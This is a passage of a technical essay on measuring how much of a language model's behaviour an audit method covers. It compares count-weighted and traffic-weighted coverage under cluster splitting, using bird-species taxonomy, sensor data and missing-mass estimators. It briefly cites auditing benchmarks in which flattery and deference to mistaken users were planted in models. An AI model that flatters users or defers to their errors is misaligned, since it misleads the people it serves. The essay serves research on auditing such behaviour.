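Splitting every cluster into the same number of parts makes the ratio 1, so C_0 does not change. The ratio is also 1 if found and missed clusters have the same average r, even when individual clusters differ. A finer taxonomy therefore changes the score only when the average r differs between the two groups. That is hard to rule out in practice, because the constant factor between levels of a Clio hierarchy is only an average, and one parent may have three children while another has thirty.

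If the analyst splits every cluster that exceeds a set share of traffic, C_0 approaches C_1 as that ceiling falls. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, clusters 1 to 4 become 8, 5, 3 and 2 pieces and the other six stay whole, so method A has found 18 of 24 (75 per cent). With a ceiling of 1 per cent it has found 90 of 103 (87.4 per cent), and with a ceiling of 0.1 per cent, 900 of 1,001 (89.9 per cent), close to its C_1 of 90 per cent. When the number of pieces is proportional to traffic, every piece has the same share, so counting pieces amounts to counting conversations. A clustering program that places more clusters where conversations are dense would push C_0 towards C_1 without anyone intending it.

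If a method has found at least one cluster and missed at least one, someone can deliberately split clusters to give it any coverage fraction strictly between 0 and 1. Splitting cluster 1 into 591 parts gives method A 594 clusters out of 600, or 99 per cent. Splitting cluster 5, refusals, into 391 parts gives A 4 out of 400, or 1 per cent. Both lists are shorter than the 1,000-cluster level of a Clio hierarchy. The only hard limit is that each subcluster must contain at least one conversation. In a sample of 10,000 conversations with the expected number in each cluster, A's C_0 could be as low as 0.4 per cent or as high as 99.9 per cent.

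If one method found everything that another found, and something more, it stays ahead however the clusters are split, because each split gives it at least as many new found clusters as the other method. If each method found a cluster that the other missed, an analyst can put either one ahead by splitting the right cluster enough times. A reader who sees two methods ranked by C_0 can tell which case applies from the lists of found clusters alone.

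### Weights that survive a split

C_0 and C_1 belong to the C_q family, which weights each cluster by p_i^q, and q = 1 is the only member that splitting leaves alone. To see why, divide a cluster with share p into r equal parts. Each part has the weight (p/r)^q, and there are r of them, so their combined weight is

r · (p/r)^q = r^(1−q) · p^q

The split multiplies the cluster's weight by r^(1−q), so the weight is unchanged for every r only when q = 1. The cluster gains weight when q < 1 and loses weight when q > 1. The table gives method A's score on the invented census before and after each of the two splits into equal parts.

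| q | Before, % | Found cluster 1 in ten parts, % | Missed cluster 6 in ten parts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 68.4 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 74.7 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 96.8 | 98.9 |

At q = 2 the incentive is reversed, because splitting a cluster that the method found lowers the method's score, and splitting one that it missed raises the score slightly. The curve of C_q that Chao and colleagues recommend plotting therefore pivots around its value at q = 1 when the analyst changes the taxonomy. Splitting turns one common cluster into several rarer ones, so it changes any measure that gives more weight to conversations from rare or from common clusters.

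The result extends beyond powers of p. Suppose a cluster's weight is any non-negative function f of its traffic share. A cluster with share a + b may split into two with shares a and b, so splitting preserves total weight only if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Cutting a cluster into n equal parts then gives f(p/n) = f(p)/n, which fixes f at every rational multiple of p. Because f is never negative, it also cannot fall as p rises, which fixes the values in between. So f must be a constant multiple of p. Among coverage measures whose weights depend only on traffic share, C_1 is therefore the only one that splitting always leaves unchanged.

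Splitting also leaves coverage unchanged under weights other than traffic, provided the parent's weight equals the sum of its subclusters' weights. Total words written, hours of use, and estimates of harm summed over conversations all meet this condition. The number of distinct users does not, because one person may appear in several subclusters. A severity grade given to a whole cluster also fails. If a cluster graded 5 out of 5 is split into ten subclusters that each keep the grade, its total weight rises from 5 to 50. An analyst who wants to weight by severity can instead grade each conversation and add up the grades, or divide the parent's grade among its subclusters.

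### Equal chances for unequal pieces

C_0 has a problem that philosophers know from the principle of indifference, the rule that if a person has no reason to expect one possibility more than another, each should get the same probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its modern name in 1921. He also showed that the rule in its usual form leads to contradictions, as Ramsey (1922) noted.

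The invented census produces such a contradiction. Suppose a reader knows only that method A found four of ten clusters, and wants the probability that the next conversation falls in a found one. Treating the clusters as equally likely gives 40 per cent. If the analyst had split plain compliance into ten clusters, the same reasoning would give 68.4 per cent, even though the event and the evidence about it are the same.

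The rule works well for dice. Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them hard, so the physical set-up gives each face the same chance. Nothing similar makes behaviour clusters equally likely, and their boundaries depend partly on the analyst's choice of k.

A famous geometrical version is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is a half, a third or a quarter, depending on whether one spreads probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, its end points or its midpoint. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving it. One can treat the question as several problems under one name (the "Distinction" strategy) or look for what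 would give the problem a single answer (the "Well-posing" strategy). Similarly, an auditor can treat C_0 at 10 clusters and C_0 at 1,000 as different quantities and always state which one is meant, or can look for a reason to prefer one taxonomy.

People also make this mistake when they know better. Psychologists call it partition dependence, meaning that the probability a person gives an event shifts with the number of alternatives presented. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) describes the classic experiments, which Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. Some participants estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two outcomes, yes or no. Others estimated the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions have the same correct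 answer. Across three such items, 49 per cent of the people who saw the many-outcome wording gave exactly the equal share for that number of outcomes, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw the yes-or-no wording. In another experiment, participants had real information to use, an extract from a job applicant's letter of recommendation, but the median estimates still differed, at 0.40 and 0.23.

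Ding and Feldman repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans online. They consider the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker, and they found no consistent support for one of the three original items or for the study in which people chose between bets. The bias seems real but smaller than it first appeared.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports five studies of partition dependence. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The paper's explanation is that people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little.

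This matters for C_1 as well, because its stability depends on measured shares. Suppose an auditor has no census and asks specialists how common each behaviour is. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a linear combination of the support for an event and a term for a prior belief. If that prior gives every cluster an equal share, and a is the weight the specialists put on it, their estimate for cluster i is (1 − a)·p_i + a/K. The resulting coverage is

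(1 − a)·C_1 + a·C_0

With a = 0.4, chosen only for illustration, method A would score 70 per cent instead of 90. Splitting cluster 1 into ten would raise that to 81.4 per cent, and splitting cluster 6 instead would lower it to 62.4. A traffic-weighted figure built on guessed shares is thus partly count-weighted, and an analyst can change it by splitting clusters.

### What happened when ornithologists split species

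Biologists have long been changing the units they count. Traditional bird lists use the biological species concept, which groups birds by whether they mate with one another. The phylogenetic concept separates populations that have consistent visible or genetic differences and their own evolutionary history, and lists based on it usually have more species.

For *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* (2016), Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues drew 200 species at random from a list of 9,159 and examined museum specimens of each for differences in plumage pattern, colour and shape between populations. On average, one traditional species contained 1.97 phylogenetic species. Applied to the whole list, this average gives an estimate of 18,043 species, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470.

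A doubling would not affect C_0 if every species had split in two, but 59 per cent of them stayed whole, while others became as many as 11. Barrowclough and colleagues also looked at published genetic studies of 437 species and found that, in the Americas, the average number of distinct genetic groups per species rose from 1.4 at 50 degrees north to 3.5 near the equator. Suppose a collection held every traditional species from a northern region and none from an equatorial region with the same number of species. It would have 50 per cent of the combined list. If each species split at the average rate for its region and the parts inherited their parent's status, the same collection would have 1.4/4.9, or 29 per cent, of the new list.

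The genetic averages may be too high. Solow, an outside scientist who looked over the work for Audubon's *New Study Doubles the World’s Number of Bird Species By Redefining ’Species’*, pointed out that researchers may have picked the 437 species because they were genetically interesting. Barrowclough and colleagues give the same warning, which does not apply to their random sample of 200. In a wider review, *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) also found an increase, but a smaller one. They compared cases from the literature in which biologists had classified the same organisms both ways, and the phylogenetic surveys had 48 per cent more species.

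Uneven splitting can change decisions as well as totals. In *Species concepts and setting conservation priorities*, Peterson and Navarro-Sigüenza (1999) counted the bird species that live only in Mexico and found 101 under the biological species concept and 249 under the phylogenetic one. The number confined to one of the country's 35 regions rose from 24 to 97. Under the biological concept, only the Revillagigedo Islands stood out, with four such species. Under the phylogenetic concept, Cozumel and the volcanic belt across the central mainland had nine each. An official who funded the regions with the most unique species would have chosen different regions depending on the concept used.

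Splitting does not always change a ranking. Peterson (2006) reports that Fjeldså (2003) concluded from a detailed analysis that species concepts did not affect conservation priorities. The covariance formula allows for both outcomes, since a ranking changes only if splitting affects some of the ranked items more than others.

Revisions can shrink a list too. *Biased-corrected richness estimates for the Amazonian tree flora* updated the species names in a 2013 dataset, and the estimated number of tree species fell by 7.6 to 24.8 per cent, depending on the estimation method. The update reduced the number of rarer species in the data. If behaviour taxonomies are similar, C_0 will be least stable in the rare clusters that people often cite as the reason for using it.

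### A taxonomy fixed for independent reasons

A defender of C_0 can reply that these problems disappear if someone settles the taxonomy in advance, for reasons unrelated to the score. This is Shackel's Well-posing strategy, and it succeeds for some lists. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their 14 behaviours in AuditBench before any auditor ran, so "nine of 14" is a fact about the audit that later regrouping can't change. Similarly, if a company's policy names 20 prohibited behaviours and requires a separate safeguard for each, an item without a safeguard is unfinished whatever its traffic, and counting items is the natural way to measure progress.

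In both cases C_0 measures coverage of a particular list, which is narrower than coverage of the model's behaviour. AuditBench treats flattery and deference to mistaken users as separate behaviours. Another team might reasonably have planted a single behaviour instead, such as telling users what they want to hear, which would have reduced the denominator from 14 to 13.

Fixing the list early stops an analyst from adjusting it to suit the result. Biologists have had a similar worry about species lists. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* notes that newly split species have smaller populations and ranges, so more of them meet the criteria for being threatened, and raises the question of whether conservation aims are influencing taxonomy. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, a study of the specialist groups behind the international list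 of threatened species, reports that later analyses of birds and primates suggest conservation concerns do not typically motivate splitting. That finding may not carry over to an AI developer that draws up the taxonomy for its own audit, because the developer has a more direct interest in the score than most taxonomists have in a species count.

Honest analysts may still disagree about how finely to divide clusters. *Conceptual and empirical advances in Neotropical biodiversity research* gives two examples from palm trees. One specialist treatment of the genus *Attalea* has 29 species, and another, published four years later, has 65. For *Coccothrinax* the numbers are 14 and 53. These experts had physical specimens, and analysts have less to go on when dividing behaviour into clusters. Two audits could therefore use a shorter and a longer list of clusters, each fixed in advance, and report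 different values of C_0.

Explicit criteria help reduce disagreement about where to split. According to the Red List study, bird specialists settled their differences by adopting shared criteria, which all the bird groups seem to accept, while mammal specialists still use different species concepts. In a more direct test by Barrowclough and colleagues, three of them each applied the same criteria to a third of the sample. Their averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48 phylogenetic species per traditional one. Multiplied by 9,159, the lowest gives about 15,200 species and the highest about 22,700. The three distributions had the same median and did not differ significantly, and some of the spread may come from which birds each person happened to get. Shared criteria seem to make counts roughly repeatable, more so than for the palms, but not precise enough to establish a small difference in C_0 between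 two methods.

Even a repeatable list needs a separate argument for counting its items equally. *Does biogeography need species* makes this point about species, calling them non-equivalent units that are useful for reference but problematic for analysis. It suggests comparing lineages matched on a property such as age or geographical range. An auditor could match behaviours similarly, for example by requiring each cluster to correspond to one safeguard or one policy clause. The chosen property then determines what C_0 measures. If the property is traffic, every cluster has the same share and C_0 equals C_1.

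Where no such property is available, an auditor can still calculate how uneven the splitting would have to be to overturn a result. A method with a C_0 of 80 per cent has found four clusters for each one it missed. To bring C_0 down to 50 per cent, another analyst would have to split the missed clusters four times as finely as the found ones. The genetic studies of birds had a ratio of 2.5 between the equator and 50 degrees north. Unevenness of that size would put C_0 anywhere from 62 to 91 per cent, depending on which clusters the analyst split more finely.

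## What splitting does when subclusters are scored afresh

C_1 kept its value through every split so far because each subcluster inherited its parent's label. Under fresh scoring, an auditor judges each subcluster found or not found on its own evidence, so subclusters of one parent can get different labels. For example, the reassurance anchor that Min and colleagues tested relied on recent tool errors. If an analyst split unfounded reassurance into cases that follow a tool error and cases that follow a user's complaint, the anchor would get credit for the first subcluster but probably not for the second. With inherited labels, it would get credit for both.

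### Three rules for calling a parent found

Let c_ij be the found status of subcluster j of cluster i. Before the split, cluster i adds p_i·c_i to C_1. After the split, its subclusters add p_i1·c_i1 + p_i2·c_i2 + …, which may be a different amount. The size and direction of the difference depend on how the auditor scored the parent when the method had found only part of it.

Many auditors count a cluster as found after a single example, so a tester who provokes one flattering reply lists "flattery" as found. Under this rule, a found parent cluster contributes its whole share p_i to C_1. After the parent is split, only the subclusters that the method found contribute, and their shares add up to at most p_i. A parent with no found subcluster contributes nothing before or after the split. Splitting can therefore lower C_1 but cannot raise it.

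A stricter auditor might count a cluster as found only if the method has found every subtype in it. This reverses the inequality, so splitting can only raise C_1 or leave it unchanged. A parent with any missing subtype contributes nothing before the split, but its found subtypes count afterwards.

The auditor can also give the parent partial credit, equal to the share of its traffic that lies in found subtypes:

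s_i = (p_i1·c_i1 + p_i2·c_i2 + …) / p_i

Multiplying by p_i gives exactly what the subclusters contribute after the split, so C_1 does not change. By the law of total probability, the chance that a random conversation lies in a found subtype is the sum, over all clusters, of the chance that it falls in the cluster times the chance of a found subtype within that cluster. This sum is the same however the analyst draws the clusters.

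Under a threshold rule, splitting a cluster can raise or lower C_1. Suppose a cluster counts as found once the method has found subtypes holding 70 per cent of its traffic. Splitting a found cluster can then lower C_1 by up to 30 per cent of that cluster's share, and splitting a missed cluster can raise C_1 by up to nearly 70 per cent of that cluster's share.

### Method A after a ten-way split

Method A found the four most common clusters in the invented census, including plain compliance, which has 40 per cent of the traffic. Suppose the analyst splits plain compliance into ten subtypes, and A turns out to have found only some of them, which together hold 6 per cent of all traffic. The other three clusters that A found still contribute 25 + 15 + 10 = 50 per cent.

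| Rule for scoring the parent | C_1 before the split, % | C_1 after the split, % |
|---|---|---|
| One found subtype is enough | 90 | 56 |
| Every subtype must be found | 50 | 56 |
| Share of the parent's traffic found | 56 | 56 |

The last column is the same in every row because it depends only on the subtypes' own labels. Under the first rule, A loses 34 points, although the model, the traffic and A's findings have not changed. Those points come from conversations in subtypes that A never found, which the original 90 per cent included as covered.

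C_0 depends on how many subtypes A found, whatever their size. If a single subtype holds the 6 per cent, A has found 4 of 19 clusters, and C_0 falls from 40 per cent to 21.1 per cent. If seven small subtypes hold it, A has found 10 of 19, and C_0 rises to 52.6 per cent. The same split with the same traffic can therefore lower or raise C_0, while C_1 is 56 per cent in both cases. When an analyst splits a found cluster into r parts and the method has found k of them, C_0 rises if (k − 1)/(r − 1) is greater than the old C_0. For method A, C_0 rises if it has found at least five of the ten subtypes.

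The comparison with method B also depends on how many subtypes A found. B found the other six clusters but none of the plain compliance subtypes, so its C_0 falls from 60 per cent to 6/19, or 31.6 per cent. A scores lower than B if it found one or two subtypes, the same if it found three, and higher if it found four or more. Under traffic weights A stays ahead however many it found, but its lead shrinks from 80 points to 46.

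Together, the first two rules bound the result of any further splitting. Making the clusters finer can never raise C_1 under the one-example rule or lower it under the every-subtype rule, and the two figures meet when there is nothing left to divide. An auditor who knows which clusters the method found completely and which only in part can calculate both figures on the existing taxonomy. For method A they are 90 and 50 per cent, provided that A found everything in clusters 2 to 4. Any finer taxonomy would give a C_1 between those limits, whichever of the three rules the auditor used. A wide gap is a sign that the coverage figure depends heavily on the level of detail.

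### Under-supported traffic in sensor and hospital data

The nearest published measurements of this effect come from outside language models. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, ask how much of a system's deployment falls in "states", meaning combinations of conditions, for which the available data contain too few examples. With n observations, of which N_n(x) fall in state x, and P(x) for the state's share of deployment, their measure is

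B_n(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states with N_n(x) < τ

where τ is the smallest number of examples that counts as enough. In the terms used here, 1 − B_n(τ) is a C_1 with c_i = 1 for every cluster that has at least τ examples. At τ = 1 the measure reduces to the one-example rule, and B_n(1) is the unseen mass.

Splitting states can only increase B_n(τ), because no part of a state has more examples than the whole. Pal and colleagues make the equivalent point that merging states gives a lower bound on the blind-spot mass of the finer ones. Splitting can reduce coverage more when τ is above 1 than under the one-example rule, because a parent may have enough examples when none of its parts does. In a sample of 10,000 conversations that matches the invented census's expected counts, only cluster 10 has fewer than five examples, so the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 is 0.01 per cent. If the analyst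 divides cluster 8 into ten groups of four conversations, the blind-spot mass rises to 0.41 per cent, even though the sample contains examples of every group.

Pal and colleagues demonstrate refinement on PAMAP2, a public collection of recordings from people wearing motion sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. They used 1,533 five-second windows from two participants, covering 14 labelled activities. At first, each activity was one state. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six bins, gave 44 observed states, and then adding the intensity of rotation, in three bins, gave 78. Both refinements left more of the data under-supported than the activity labels alone. The paper plots this increase but gives no values. The drop in the average number of windows per state, from about 110 to 35 and then to 20, suggests a cause.

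At a threshold of five, the effect is limited because an under-supported state has at most four windows. This means 78 such states could hold at most 312 of the 1,533 windows, or 20 per cent. With 14 states, the limit is below 4 per cent.

Pal and colleagues report a far higher headline result, a blind-spot mass of 0.949 at τ = 5. It comes from 275 admissions in a public subset of MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, with the first four characters of the main diagnosis code as the state. They obtained the same value for their own wrist-sensor recordings after dividing tilt and movement even more finely. They take the match between such different fields as evidence that under-supported states are a general problem in machine learning.

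The agreement between the hospital and wrist-sensor figures may owe more to how finely the researchers divided each sample than to anything the two fields share. In the hospital data, 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred four times or fewer, and at most two codes can have occurred five times or more. One would expect this from a few hundred admissions and a detailed list of diagnoses. The wrist-sensor data contain 1,674 windows and 12 activities. With the activities alone as states, fewer than 3 per cent of the windows could be under-supported at this threshold. To reach 94.9 per cent, assuming that every window entered the calculation, the finer scheme must have produced roughly 400 states or more, with about four windows each on average. The same recordings can thus give a figure below 3 per cent or close to 95 per cent, depending on how finely they are divided.

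The samples are also weaker than their sizes suggest. In PAMAP2 a new window starts every 2.5 seconds, so each one overlaps the next by half, and the 1,533 windows contain far fewer than 1,533 independent observations. The estimate of P(x) is a second weakness. The abstract presents the method as Good–Turing estimation, which uses the categories seen once to estimate the total probability of categories not yet seen. The reported results instead use plug-in probabilities, N_n(x)/n, which assign zero probability to every unobserved state. B_n(1) is therefore always zero, and the published figures leave out the unseen mass.

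Pal and colleagues also derive what they call a coverage-imposed ceiling on accuracy. Overall accuracy equals (1 − B) times the accuracy in supported states plus B times the accuracy in the others. This too is the law of total probability, and it holds for any division into states. The formula implies a ceiling only if the system performs badly in states with few examples, and showing that requires separate evidence. For example, a program that recognises walking may not need five examples of walking at every tilt of the sensor.

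Their version for unequal risks multiplies each state's share of traffic by a weight for how much harm an error would do. In an example with a threshold of 150 windows, walking has 307 windows and counts as supported. Forward and backward falls have 122 each and do not, although they carry five times walking's weight. Splitting a state increases its influence if states are weighted by severity grade alone, but not if the harm weight is multiplied by traffic share.

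*Blind-Spot Mass* is a single preprint about sensor readings and diagnoses, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in language-model behaviour. Two of its three authors, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), had already applied the measure in *The Stochastic Gap* to a much larger record, a multinational company's purchasing log with 1,595,923 events from 251,734 purchases. They defined the state at three levels of detail.

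| What defines a state | States observed | Traffic in states with under 200 events, % | Traffic in states with under 1,000 events, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 42 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Activity, item type, invoice-checking rule | 190 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| All of these, plus value and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 1.08 | 4.60 |

Under-supported traffic also grows at each step here, rising about twentyfold from the first row to the last at the higher threshold. It remains small, even though the thresholds are 40 and 200 times as high as the one used for the 0.949 figure. The log averages nearly 2,400 events for each of its 668 states. Pal and Bhattacharya paired each state with the step that followed it and got 3,262 combinations, and 12.5 per cent of the transitions fell in combinations with fewer than 1,000 examples. A log with enough data for recognising situations can therefore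 still have too little for judging what happens next in each of them, which is closer to what an audit of an agent would need.

Pal and Bhattacharya warn that dividing states along irrelevant lines could reduce or distort the blind-spot mass. For a fixed log, such a split can inflate the figure but cannot reduce it, provided every event stays in and the analyst only divides existing states. For example, splitting flattery by day of the week would create seven subclusters, some of which might have too few examples to pass. Those failures would not show that the auditor had overlooked a distinct behaviour.

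The two ways of labelling subclusters differ in how far they assume evidence about one subtype applies to another. Inherited status assumes that it applies fully, while fresh scoring assumes that it doesn't apply at all. The first assumption is nearly right for days of the week, but the second is better for the reassurance anchor because the search rule depended on a signal that one subtype lacked. Flattery about essays and flattery about business plans could fall anywhere between these extremes, and an auditor can check by testing the method on conversations of both kinds before deciding how to score the rest.

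### Prompt fragments counted at two levels of detail

There is almost no similar evidence about language-model failures. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), nobody had yet published a curve showing how many categories of a failure taxonomy appear as the sample grows. The closest substitute comes from *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to find the best possible prompt for a task and estimate how much improvement the search had missed. It broke candidate prompts into short instructions, such as one to avoid filler words, and treated each distinct instruction as a species.

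For each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), they collected 180 instructions in three separate runs of 60. They counted two instructions as the same if their words overlapped enough, measuring overlap as the number of words the two share divided by the number of different words across both. The fine clustering required an overlap of at least 0.5, and the coarse clustering at least 0.25. For example, the invented instructions "give a short answer" and "answer in one short phrase" share two of seven different words, an overlap of 0.29, so only the coarse rule would match them.

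At each point in the sequence, Spangher and colleagues estimated the chance that the next instruction would be new. They averaged the curve over 150 random orderings because instructions from one run arrive together, which would distort it. With fine clusters, the chance stayed near 1 throughout because nearly every instruction was its own species, so the search seemed to have barely started after 180 draws. With coarse clusters, the same instructions gave finite estimates of the total number of species, about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions.

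If "found" means seen at least once, the C_1 of such a search is 1 minus the chance that the next draw is new. On the same data, C_1 was close to zero at the fine level and higher at the coarse one. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the supply of instructions runs out depends on the level of detail and not on the task. Their evidence that it depends on the level of detail is strong. Taken literally, the claim that it doesn't depend on the task goes too far, because under one coarse rule the estimate for IFBench was nearly three times the estimate for HoVer, and the task may account for part of that difference.

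The estimates are too uncertain to settle the point. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, the coarse estimate was 337, but leaving out one of the three runs at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. Using a more capable model to propose the instructions raised the estimate to 1,061. The formula is designed to give a lower bound and assumes independent draws, but each run produced its instructions as a batch. Grouping by word overlap also separates paraphrases that use different words, so the curves overstate how often something new appears. The estimates are also for prompt fragments, which are inputs to a model, and behaviour might cluster more readily because many different instructions can lead to the same kind of reply.

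There is some evidence that it does. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for language-model failures, reports that its failure clusters stayed highly stable across a wide range of clustering settings. *The Architecture of Errors* cites another taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, that settled at 17 categories over more than 10,000 failures. If failures tend to fall into a few recurring groups, two analysts are more likely to draw similar lists, which would help C_0 as well as C_1. A stable list of 17 broad categories still doesn't settle how to score coverage, because a method could find one example in each category and miss most of the failures inside them.

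### Every conversation as its own cluster

An analyst can usually go on splitting until each cluster contains one conversation, because long conversations rarely repeat word for word. In a sample of N conversations, each cluster then has a share of 1/N, so C_0 and C_1 both equal the proportion of conversations that the method caught. The three scoring rules also give the same result, since a cluster of one conversation has no subtypes to miss. If the taxonomy instead has a single cluster, "the model responds", the one-example rule gives a score of 100 per cent to every method that has found anything.

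The earlier example of a person who reads 100 random conversations from the invented census illustrates the cases in between. The table gives the reader's expected scores with the original ten clusters, and after the analyst divides each cluster into 10, 100 or 1,000 equal parts and credits the reader only for the parts that appear in those 100 conversations.

| Clusters | Expected C_0, % | Expected C_1, % |
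|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.5 | 99.1 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 83.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

If subclusters inherited their parent's status, both columns would keep their first-row values. When subclusters are scored afresh, C_1 is no more stable than C_0 here. At 1,000 clusters, the bottom level in the Clio example, C_1 has fallen by more than three quarters. With further splitting, it keeps falling towards the share of all traffic that the reader has read, which is 0.01% for 100 conversations out of a million.

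A bigger sample would not fix the figure. If no conversation in it repeats, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 100 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for that estimate, which is about 5 points for 10,000 independent conversations at 95 per cent confidence. At least about 94 per cent of future traffic would therefore belong to clusters absent from the sample.

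In the limit, a program that searches every log scores differently from a reader, because it can catch conversations that no person has read. If each known case were its own cluster, the reassurance anchor's coverage of those cases would be 63 per cent, the same as its s_i for the undivided cluster. The reader's score collapses because fresh scoring gives no credit for generalising. Someone who has read 100 conversations could probably predict much of what the next user will see, but that knowledge doesn't count towards their score when no two conversations share a cluster.

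## Estimating both fractions from a sample of conversations

An auditor never sees all of a model's traffic, and any sample will miss some behaviour clusters. A cluster missing from a large sample probably has a tiny share of traffic, so leaving it out barely affects C_1. But it counts as much as any other cluster in the denominator of C_0, and there may be any number of such clusters, because a small share of traffic can contain many different behaviours.

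*A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* (Kortmann, Chao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary community of 103 species. Three dominant species make up 50, 30 and 15 per cent of the individuals, and the other hundred make up 0.05 per cent each. If three observations happen to catch one individual of each dominant species, the sample covers 95 per cent of the individuals but only 3 per cent of the species. With 100 random observations, the sample is expected to cover about 95 per cent of the individuals and 8 per cent of the species.

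C_1 can therefore sound high even when the sample misses most of the list. Kortmann and colleagues collected insects from traps at 179 sites in Bavaria. The traffic-weighted figure ranged from 98.1 to 99.9 per cent, and they consider 98 per cent relatively low. Samples from arable land were more complete than samples from forests, which have more diverse insect communities. Similarly, 10,000 conversations would probably cover more of the behaviour of a customer-service bot than of a general assistant.

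### The Good–Turing estimate of unseen traffic

Clusters that appear exactly once in the sample (singletons) provide the information needed to estimate the unseen mass, which lies in clusters absent from the sample. Let f_1 be the number of singletons in a sample of n independent conversations.

A cluster with share p_i appears exactly once with probability n·p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1), because any of the n conversations could be the one that falls in it and the other n − 1 must fall elsewhere. Adding this up over all clusters gives the expected value of f_1, written E[f_1]. Dividing by n gives

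E[f_1] / n = sum of p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The right-hand side is also the expected unseen mass after n − 1 conversations, since (1 − p_i)^(n−1) is the chance that all of them missed cluster i, and p_i is that cluster's share of traffic. So the auditor can use f_1/n to estimate the unseen mass without knowing how many clusters exist.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) also describes the estimate as a form of cross-validation. The auditor sets aside one conversation at a time and checks whether its cluster appears among the rest. The cluster is absent only if that conversation is its sole member in the sample, so the proportion of conversations whose cluster is absent is f_1/n.

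Suppose a sample of 10,000 conversations contains 200 clusters, of which 50 appear once and 20 appear twice. The estimated unseen mass is 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent. If a method found clusters that hold 90 per cent of the sampled conversations, its C_1 would be about 89.6 per cent if it found none of the unseen clusters and 90.1 per cent if it found all of them. Finding the unseen clusters can therefore raise C_1 by no more than about half a percentage point.

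The estimate is also precise. On average it differs from the true unseen mass by at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points here. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive its expected squared error for large samples, which is approximately

(1/n) · [2f_2/n + (f_1/n)·(1 − f_1/n)]

where f_2 is the number of clusters seen twice, and both counts stand for their expected values. Putting in the invented counts and taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.09 points. Under the least favourable set of shares it would be about 0.8 points, and Rajaraman and colleagues show that no other estimator could guarantee a typical error below about 0.5. The 5-point bound quoted earlier for a sample of this size is wider because it has to hold with 95 per cent confidence.

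These are absolute errors, which are less reassuring when the unseen mass is tiny. An auditor who wants to know whether it is 0.01 or 0.02 per cent needs an estimate whose ratio to the true value is close to 1. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can achieve this for every possible set of shares, however large the sample. They construct pairs of populations that can produce the same sample, although the unseen mass is 1.4 times as large in one as in the other. Any estimator would give the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also concludes that relative accuracy requires assumptions about the shares.

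Good–Turing achieves relative accuracy when the shares have a long tail, as in a power law. Huang and colleagues catalogued many rare values, which suggests that behaviour clusters may have such a tail, but nobody has established this for a full census of behaviour.

### A lower bound on the number of clusters

To estimate C_0, the auditor needs f_0, the number of clusters the sample missed. The usual estimate, called Chao1, comes from comparing three expected counts:

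- E[f_0] = sum of (1 − p_i)^n
- E[f_1] = n · sum of p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n−1)
- E[f_2] = (n(n−1)/2) · sum of p_i²·(1 − p_i)^(n−2)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products: its square is at most the product of the two sums of squares. For each cluster, take (1 − p_i)^(n/2) as one factor and p_i·(1 − p_i)^(n/2−1) as the other. Their products add up to E[f_1]/n, and their squares add up to E[f_0] and 2E[f_2]/(n(n−1)). The inequality then gives

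E[f_0] ≥ ((n−1)/n) · E[f_1]² / (2E[f_2])

For a large sample the first factor is almost 1. Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives

estimated minimum number of clusters = clusters seen + f_1² / (2f_2)

In the invented case this is 200 + 2,500/40, or about 262. A method that found 120 of the 200 clusters in the sample appears to have a C_0 of 60 per cent. But its C_0 is at most about 46 per cent if it found none of the clusters missing from the sample, and at least about 70 per cent if it found all of them, perhaps because testers provoked behaviour that no sampled user had met.

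Chao and colleagues explain that the estimate is nearly unbiased if the rare species are about equally rare, and is otherwise too low. It can be far too low, as two invented populations show. Each would produce on average 50 clusters seen once and 20 seen twice. In the first, the rare clusters are 139 behaviours with 0.008 per cent of traffic each, and the sample misses about 62 of them. In the second, 74 behaviours have 0.02 per cent each, and another 30,000 have one ten-millionth of the traffic each. The sample misses about ten of the 74 and nearly all of the 30,000.

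The unseen mass is 0.5 per cent in both populations. A method that found 120 of the sampled clusters and no others would have a C_0 of 46 per cent in the first population and 0.4 per cent in the second. The auditor can't determine from the counts f_1 and f_2 which value is right.

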